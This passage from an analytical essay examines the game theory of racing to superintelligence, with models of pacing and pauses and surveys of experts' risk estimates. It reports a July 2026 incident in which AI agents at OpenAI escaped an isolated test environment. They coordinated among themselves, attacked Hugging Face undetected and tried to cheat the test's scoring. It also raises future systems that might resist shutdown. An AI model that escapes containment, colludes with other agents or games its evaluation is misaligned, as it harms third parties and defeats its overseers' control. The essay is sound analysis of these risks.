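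They understate their case in one respect. They subtract the dangers of a race from the payoff for racing together but not from the payoff for racing alone, even though a lone racer can also lose control. If they also subtracted one point from the payoff for racing alone, the game would be a stag hunt even before they counted any benefit from cooperation.

People who expect a race to be dangerous also worry about more than an AI with the wrong goals. Someone could use an obedient AI to seize power, governments could start a war to stop one another, many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over control. Making AI obey its owners would not by itself prevent any of these. A faster race also gives safety researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, and a test that reveals a danger does little good if competition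 keeps the developer from stopping.

Both papers are less convincing when the advantage is large but arrives gradually. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, developers would have more time to work on control, and the prisoner's dilemma could return. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. The two may be hard to separate if the same improvements that make companies' commercial products better also bring them closer to superintelligence.

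### How large the winner's advantage would be

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on the winner being able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. Very advanced AI might easily overpower a country with today's systems, but not necessarily one whose systems are only a generation behind the leader's. Leads are also hard to keep. Followers can learn from the leader's models, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, which is too low to stop a determined state from stealing their systems. Theft makes winning less valuable, but it also gives a powerful model to a state that may not know how to control it.

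Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a country that can still retaliate is not at the winner's mercy. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences impenetrable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a reply from James Fearon, a contributor to the Perry World House volume, that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare people guessing what a superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

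The best argument for expecting a large advantage is still that AI research may be automated, which could greatly speed up progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the resulting AI, and then no state would have won.

Leaders' beliefs about this are as important as who is right. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that will act as if *W* were close to 1, even if spies and nuclear submarines would keep it much lower.

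### Leaders who fear defeat as much as extinction

Some leaders might accept a serious risk of extinction to avoid losing. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could reason the same way about AI.

Suppose a state in the worked example rates defeat at −4, the same as a catastrophe. At 15 per cent risk, pausing alone is now worth −4 and mutual racing about −1.9. Pausing is the better choice only if the state is at least about 89 per cent sure that its rival will pause too, up from 63 per cent. But the game still becomes a stag hunt at 10 per cent risk, because a state doesn't risk defeat if neither side is building superintelligence.

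That last result holds only if the pause stops the contest. If both states just slow down, and each is equally likely to win, mutual restraint carries a 50 per cent chance of a defeat worth −4. Its average value falls from 0.5 to −1.5, and the threshold rises from 10 to 50 per cent. States that dread losing may therefore find a complete halt easier to accept than a slower race, although a halt is the more drastic commitment. A slower race would appeal to them more if the loser's safety were guaranteed.

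Such a guarantee would also help discourage a laggard that is tempted to gamble. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with a gap of 0.2, the cost at which the laggard prefers a mutual pause falls from 3.6 to 2.2 when *W* is reduced from 1 to 0.7. A leader could reduce *W* by credibly promising to share the benefits of superintelligence. It could also share its safety techniques, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, no state gains if its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology can also persuade a state that had been holding back to go ahead.

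### Two equilibria and invented payoffs

In a stag hunt, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the shared danger is large. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could come to trust each other by showing that they were reliably rational, but rational states still race if each expects the other to. In the worked example, a state that had no idea what its rival would do, and so put the odds at 50 per cent, would race if the risk were 15 per cent and pause only if it were above 18 per cent. Katzke and Futerman argue more convincingly that checks on compliance could establish some trust, which would then grow as both sides kept to the agreement.

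Early expectations therefore matter a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many developers published their models. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument in October 2026, finding little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence and noting that the US government has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If they are right, American talk of a race could create one by convincing the Chinese government that restraint is hopeless. However, a country without a crash programme is not necessarily pausing, and companies in both countries continue to build more capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say what a state should do if it is certain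 that its rival will race.

A sceptic can fairly object that whoever builds the model chooses the payoffs, including the value of a mutual pause. If a mutual pause is worth *m* instead of 0.5, the threshold becomes (1 − *m*)/(1 + *C*). With *C* at 4, the threshold is 4 per cent if *m* is 0.8 and 16 per cent if *m* is 0.2. A leader who hoped that superintelligence would soon cure the diseases of old age might set *m* low, because that leader could die during a long pause, before any cure arrived, while someone content with the world as it is would set it high.

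The formulas show which disagreements would change the decision, but not which values are right. If two leaders accept every payoff in the worked example, but one puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other at 20, the first sees a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt, and that difference alone is enough to make both race.

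## Why decision-makers disagree about the size of the risk

Leaders act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. In the worked example, a worried leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, while a sceptic puts it at 2 per cent and so sees a prisoner's dilemma. The worried leader will still race if they think there is more than a 56 per cent chance that the rival is a sceptic. Two worried leaders can therefore end up racing because each mistakes the other for a sceptic.

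The result is different if a second racer adds danger. Suppose the worried leader thinks that joining the race would raise the risk from 20 to 35 per cent. Staying out is then the better choice, and the sceptic builds superintelligence alone, so the least worried leader determines how much risk everyone else faces.

### What AI researchers believe

The largest recent survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four rounds since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, but did not publish the results until September 2026. About one in ten replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey asked how likely further progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".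 *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the previous round. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, up from 16.2 per cent.

A quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this that the field can't agree on anything. In the worked example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at 10 per cent, which is also the median researcher's estimate. The comparison is rough because the survey question has no deadline and covers every path AI might take, while the threshold concerns only the danger that racing adds.

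Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a comment on the 2023 round, objects that the framing of the questions encourages apocalyptic answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, randomly chosen respondents received one of three versions of the question, and the median was 5 or 10 per cent for each, so a single phrase is unlikely to explain the result. But people who have never worked out an estimate may choose 5 or 10 because they are small round numbers, and if so, the difference between them means little. Wording certainly matters elsewhere in the survey. Respondents thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave a date of 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

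Experts also give figures of 10 per cent or more for quite different events, and a minister who saw them all in one briefing could easily mistake them for agreement. A panel of 272 experts, which researchers at MIT questioned in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the definition of a catastrophe included financial losses of $100 billion. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert thinks this is 10 per cent likely by 2100 if AI improves rapidly up to 2030. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks it more than 10 per cent likely that AI will kill everyone within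 a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Experts asked the same question about the same event can give very different answers. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts whether advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

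### How fast AI might improve itself

Some of this disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If it improves slowly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, as the institute defines one, at 2 per cent instead of 10. Twenty-two researchers published a paper on 28 September 2026 arguing that progress could become very fast. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Once AI systems could do the same work, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and those copies could help build AI systems that are even better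 at research.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much progress extra research effort brings, which the paper calls *r*. When *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Past data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9. 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* reports that if similar returns continued after full automation, AI could be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half, making a year's progress at today's rate in five weeks. That is a big assumption, because people did nearly all the research behind those estimates. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper acknowledges that hardware shortages, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this acceleration.

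Hinton and his co-authors warn that superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control, and that a modest lead could become a decisive one. An official who came to believe in an intelligence explosion would therefore have a reason to hold back, but could instead want to race harder for the decisive lead. Many researchers don't believe in an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities, describes a field divided over whether one could happen, when, and how dangerous it would be.

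### The case against alarm

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the prediction. She argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, or it becomes like a religious argument. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues that designing a lethal virus is only the start. Somebody then has to carry out many delicate steps in the right order and at the right temperature, and one mistake ruins the work. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that a virus escaping from a laboratory worries him much more.

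Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the extinction arguments as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The same article cites RAND researchers who concluded in 2025 that nuclear weapons' safeguards prevent AI from causing their use "at present", but that this could change if armed forces brought AI into the chain of decisions.

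People who expect a catastrophe reply that a much cleverer AI could trick a laboratory worker into doing the delicate steps, or use an automated laboratory. Xing's argument is sound for today's systems. Whether it holds for a superintelligence depends on how much of the difficulty comes from ignorance, which intelligence can remedy, and how much from slow trial and error with living material. Khlaaf's objection applies most strongly to precise percentages. But researchers can test for some of the steps towards a catastrophe, such as AI agents escaping from environments meant to contain them.

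A low estimate of the risk can also depend on the expectation that people will act to reduce it. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters thought a catastrophe on that scale less likely because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. A government that used such a forecast to justify making no rules would undermine the assumption behind it.

### What the public believes

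Ordinary people in Western countries are more alarmed than many of the researchers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In mid-September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and about half in each country wanted a pause, according to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

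Americans are divided over how to handle competition with other countries over AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent said safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent said the reverse, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But in the Public First poll, nearly half of Trump's voters wanted the United States to keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September found that 63 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats worried about losing the race, Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports.

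None of these polls included China, so they cannot help an American president judge whether the Chinese public would support restraint. Respondents also gave up nothing by stating their opinions. In the YouGov survey, 85 per cent of the people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, but nobody asked them how much of that help they would give up.

### Why the disagreement lasts

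Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk of losing control of one. Each person's estimate therefore depends heavily on what they already believed about technology and human institutions.

AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence. The September paper relies on Anthropic's own report that in August, AI systems did 26 per cent of its internal AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Outsiders cannot independently produce such a figure. A foreign government knows even less, and may suspect that a company publishes whatever suits it.

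The people who do see the evidence have interests of their own. Warnings can make a company's product seem powerful, while reassurance can keep regulators away. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advises people to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. She is one of twelve current and former laboratory employees whom the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed on video. Another, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of extinction at about a half. But Palisade found these people through its own contacts, and safety-team members are over-represented among them. Similarly, a country that is behind in AI gains if the leading country slows down, so the leading country has reason to discount its rival's warnings.

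Most public statements do little to overcome this suspicion, because they commit the speaker to little. A statement should change a rival's mind only if someone who did not believe it would be reluctant to make it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies went on building more capable models. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, but neither runs a frontier company, so they had no training runs to cancel. Reassurances also commit the speaker to little, including Trump's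 description of the technology, reported by VOA, as "almost completely good".

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of the risk is rising, and point to open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the new AI safety institutes. These show attention, but hardly any of them required a government to give up something it wanted. Jacob Coxon gave a better sign of sincere belief in September 2026, when he gave up his job at Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, although his sincerity doesn't show that he is right about the odds.

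### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. At first neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew what was happening. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to insider.gr's Greek summary of a *Bloomberg* article.

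One can read these events as ordinary security failures, in which companies built weak barriers and badly designed tests. They also fit the fear of losing control, since the agents pursued a goal their makers had not intended, worked together and escaped notice. But people could still stop the agents. Broad and Metz note that companies like OpenAI can currently shut off systems that misbehave, and that the worry is about future systems that might resist.

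How much such an event should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely the event would be in a world where superintelligence is very dangerous than in one where it isn't. If it would be twice as likely, a leader who began at 2 per cent should rise to about 4 per cent, and one who began at 20 per cent should rise to about 33 per cent. The same evidence leaves the first leader well below the 10 per cent threshold of the worked example. To reach it, that leader would have to see an event more than five times as likely in the dangerous world.

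There is little evidence that the incidents changed estimates of extinction risk. Both the AI Impacts survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's took place before July. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, but he may have had reasons other than the incidents, such as how fast models were improving. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade, which he gave while still calling the risk from present models low. Etzioni and Guerrero-Saade made their dismissive remarks two months after the attack. Among the public, the share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose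 from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. Chance alone could produce a change of about that size, and the question did not mention extinction. The incidents have clearly made people talk more about losing control, and they are direct evidence of poor security at AI companies.

### Whether a serious accident would bring agreement

Many people expect governments to act only after something much worse. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, predicted that deadly mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Unlike surveys and open letters, a disaster that Washington and Beijing both watched could raise each government's estimate of the danger and its confidence that the other had become more cautious, because each would know that the other had seen it too. Cooperation in a stag hunt requires both the higher estimate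 and the greater confidence.

However, the accident might come too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. That implies only about a 16 per cent chance by 2031, yet some experts expect AI to take over AI research completely within the next few years. If progress then became as fast as the September paper suggests, the first serious failure might be irreversible.

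Governments could still draw the wrong lesson from an early accident. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and governments could respond to either by improving security without slowing development. If a disaster struck one country, its rival might blame incompetence or see a chance to catch up while that country recovered. The disaster might also show how powerful the technology had become, making it seem more important to win. Repeated small accidents could even make people less afraid. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones".

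Much would depend on what governments had prepared beforehand. Liao complains that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and wants governments to work them out "before paying a terrible price". The September paper recommends developing the tools to verify an agreement in advance. Governments that had done this could propose specific limits while the alarm lasted. If they first had to argue about what had gone wrong and how to check a promise to slow down, companies might repair the particular fault and resume work before the talks produced anything.

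## Whether rivals can keep a slower pace over time

If two rivals have slowed down, perhaps because an accident frightened them both, each could still gain by speeding up while the other kept its word. But each can keep watching the other and change its own pace in response, so a side that breaks the arrangement has to expect a new race.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gets 3 points per round if both keep the slower pace, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Suppose each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, and both sides follow a grim trigger, meaning that after one breach they race in every later round. A side that keeps the slower pace expects 30 points in total. A side that breaches gets 4 points once and 2 in every later round, so it expects 22. Breaching would still earn less than 30 if the rival took six rounds to notice, but more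 if it took seven.

This threat deters only if the other side can still carry it out, and what Root calls a "wonder weapon" might leave the victim unable to retaliate at all. Suppose a breach might decide the contest and give the winner 4 in every later round. With these numbers, a breach is worth more than cooperation if the chance that it decides the contest is above 44 per cent. Cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game also breaks down when few rounds are likely to remain.

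### Two firms and a rising safety level

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its total progress so far, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety level, which represents the state of safety research or how ready institutions are, rises at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1.

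There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the safety level. Once it is above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing the frontier at speed *g*, so that it stays exactly at the safety level.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at a rate of exp(*αA* − *βB*). The results depend on *g* and four other quantities:

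- *α*, how fast a firm's profits grow as its own capability rises
- *β*, how fast they shrink as its rival's capability rises
- *r*, the discount rate, which is higher the less a firm cares about future profits
- *λ*, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make a permanent race, starting from the safety level, worth as much to the firms as the actual race

Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms' profits grow when they advance together. They find three cases:

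| Effective hazard | What can last | When *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing | *λ* below 0.5 |
| *λ* between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | *λ* from 0.5 to 1 |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not permanent racing | *λ* above 1 |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a race with joint pacing. Profits grow at *α* − *β* if both firms race and at *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to their growth but exposes them to the hazard *λ*. If *λ* is smaller than the extra growth, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together. The problem is then an externality rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither firm wants an agreement to slow down, and the firms lose only their profits in a disaster that may harm other people far more.

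The upper cutoff concerns a leader that is certain its rival will never slow down. The rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not the leader slows down, so by slowing down the leader gives up only the growth from its own progress, (1 − *g*)*α*. In return, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, the leader does better by slowing down, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

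### What the leader expects

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. For every unit of profit a firm earns at the start, permanent joint pacing is worth 0.4 and permanent joint racing about 0.345.

In their example, the leader is on the safety level with a capability of 0.2, and its rival has a capability of 0.1. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and its total payoff is 0.3396. It would have got 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it does better not to slow down against a rival committed to racing.

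If the rival slows down once it has drawn level, the paper's formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader therefore risks losing 0.005 for a chance of gaining 0.025. On these figures, it should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to join it. The leader needs so little trust because it can start racing again as soon as it sees that the rival will not slow down.

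These values are only illustrative. In one unit of time, two firms racing side by side multiply their profits by about 2.7, and the discount rate makes a profit one unit in the future worth only 5 per cent of the same profit today. The time units therefore do not represent a particular number of months.

Starting late makes pacing harder. In this model, the danger comes from having models that are too capable for the current safety level, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the safety level, two equally capable firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If the wait is longer, they do better to race for good. (This figure and the others below for a constant hazard are calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, which they do not report themselves.)

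The threat of retaliation does not change the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh show that even under a grim trigger, permanent pacing is possible only if each firm values it at least as much as a permanent race, because the threat of a race does not deter a firm that would rather race. If the firms are patient enough, both can sometimes earn more by taking turns racing ahead of the safety level than by pacing on it, so the most profitable arrangement is not always the safest.

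### Progress that a rival cannot see

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. To allow for models that companies keep in-house, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when the firm deploys it, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create risk.

A firm can then race in secret for *L* units of time before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and it keeps that lead because the rival cannot go faster than speed 1. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag. Between them, it can last only if the lag is no longer than a certain limit. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and a constant hazard above the safety level, the limits are:

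| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Extra profit from the secret lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |

The last column compares the cheating firm's profits with what it would earn at the same capability in a level race. Reducing the hazard by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times shorter. Firms that see only a moderate danger therefore need to detect a breach much sooner than firms that see a severe danger.

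In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which casts doubt on the assumption that a model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If hidden models are dangerous, a secret race is less attractive, because the cheater faces the danger sooner. But a company can also use a hidden model to speed up its research, which would make cheating more attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), gives a reason for caution. It models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. Each firm would like everyone to stop but would prefer to stop second, and each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops.

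In that model, faster news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival can follow sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a permanent race. Cooperation becomes possible again below about 0.56. The problem should be smaller if firms can restart, because a firm that stops first can then change its mind.

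### The time left to respond

Detecting a breach is of little use if it is too late to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers this problem for two countries, one six months ahead of the other in AI. The follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has fewer of these ideas left to draw on as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

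The time a follower needs to catch up shrinks during a pause that both countries observe. Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps growing, with the leader's doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. After a 24-month pause, the follower could reach the leader's frozen level in 5.7 months. The leader then has to detect a breach sooner, which requires more monitoring. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, the burden of deterring a breach outweighs the benefit of cooperation.

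In Gan's main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries keep up safety research and can verify that the other is doing so, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable. Gan uses these results to test a five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An agreement that also limited the growth of computing power should last longer, since that growth shortens the catch-up time.

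The dates are not forecasts, because Gan takes many of the inputs from the AI Futures Project's own scenario, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and assumes what each country gains from cooperating. Both countries racing also remains an equilibrium throughout. The more robust result is that a pause can become less stable even if both countries keep to it and the gap between their models stays the same.

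### Faster safety progress and patience

Firms give up less by pacing when safety progress is faster, because they can advance more quickly without taking any risk. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.6, only racing can last at *g* = 0.25, because the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.75. At *g* = 0.5, either racing or pacing can last. At *g* = 0.75, the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 0.5, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

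Stafford and colleagues found that safer technology can increase the overall danger by leading a cautious state to go ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar effect, because faster safety progress makes a race less dangerous. Faster safety progress also means that rivals give up less by pacing, and they show that this outweighs the first effect, but only if the hazard does not rise more and more steeply as the frontier moves further beyond the safety level. Someone who expects a modest overshoot to be fairly harmless and a large one to be fatal should therefore be less confident that faster safety progress helps rivals keep pacing. Even if the hazard rises in a straight line and safety progresses almost as fast as racing, a permanent race is still possible at some levels of danger.

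Patience favours pacing if the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater danger later on. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change either cutoff, but it still lengthens the lag firms can tolerate. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the longest tolerable lag from 0.61 to 0.98. A company short of money, or a leader who will soon leave office, may behave more like a firm with a high discount rate.

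### Where the model may not fit

With more than two developers, the leader cannot end the danger by reaching an understanding with one rival, because a third may race past both. The usual punishment, a return to racing, also hurts every developer that kept its word. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When they split the pool among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a certain number, firms race even though each expects to lose by achieving AGI. But restraint can still be possible with more firms. *Racing to Ruin* finds an upper limit on how far two firms will push the technology if each immediately sees when the other stops, and Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to more firms.

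Whether rivals can keep a slower pace also depends on the gap between them. *The IAEA Solution* finds that when the rewards for technological leadership are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safest outcome depends on the rival catching up with the leader and then slowing down, but the leader may be unwilling to let it catch up.

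In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody controls the safety level, but in reality AI companies do much of the research that would raise it. A race that takes researchers and computing power away from safety would lower *g* and make later cooperation harder. In Gan's model, countries can choose how much safety research to do, so continuing that research during a pause helps the agreement last.

In the model, the firms also know exactly where the safety level is and run no risk when they stay at it. In practice, developers would argue about where it was, and one that wanted to go faster could claim that safety was further ahead than it was. Pacing might also carry some danger, in which case the choice depends on how much more dangerous racing is. If the hazard is 0.6 when firms race and 0.2 when they pace, the difference is 0.4, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so both would prefer to race.

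Both firms in the model estimate the danger equally, but real decision-makers differ widely. With the same parameters and a constant hazard, a firm that estimates the hazard at 0.4 prefers a permanent race to joint pacing. A more worried rival cannot deter that firm by threatening to race, so an agreement would need some other penalty or reward.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster harms firms only by ending their profits. Executives who also cared about their own or other people's lives would have more reason to slow down. If a disaster also cost each firm an additional amount equal to the value of its business under pacing, joint pacing would become the more attractive option at a constant hazard of 0.25 instead of 0.5. But a disaster that mainly hurt outsiders and left the firms in business would give them less reason to slow down than the model implies.

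Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In one respect, the model may underestimate how willing states would be to cooperate. If AI progress only shifted power from one state to the other, *α* and *β* would be equal and the lower cutoff would fall to zero. The states would gain nothing by both going faster, so they would prefer joint pacing at any level of danger. However, racing would remain an equilibrium until *λ* exceeded (1 − *g*)*α*.

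But in the model, no firm ever wins permanently. A lead brings higher profits while it lasts, and the firm that is behind can keep developing and earning. If a state expected a few months of secret progress to give its rival lasting military control, the right to start racing again afterwards would not reassure it. It would want to know that it could detect and stop a breach before the rival gained that control.

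## Comparison with climate change, ozone and nuclear weapons

If a danger that strikes everyone makes cooperation easier, rivals should find it easier to cooperate on superintelligence than on most past problems. Past treaties provide a rough check on this prediction, as do experiments in which groups of people face a common loss. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, did much less about climate change, and limited their nuclear weapons only after a long arms race.

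### Experiments with a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people would pay to prevent a disaster that would hit each of them. The researchers divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, students could pay €0, €2 or €4 into their group's fund. They kept their remaining money if the fund reached €120, and otherwise risked losing all of it. The risk was 90 per cent for ten of the groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the rest.

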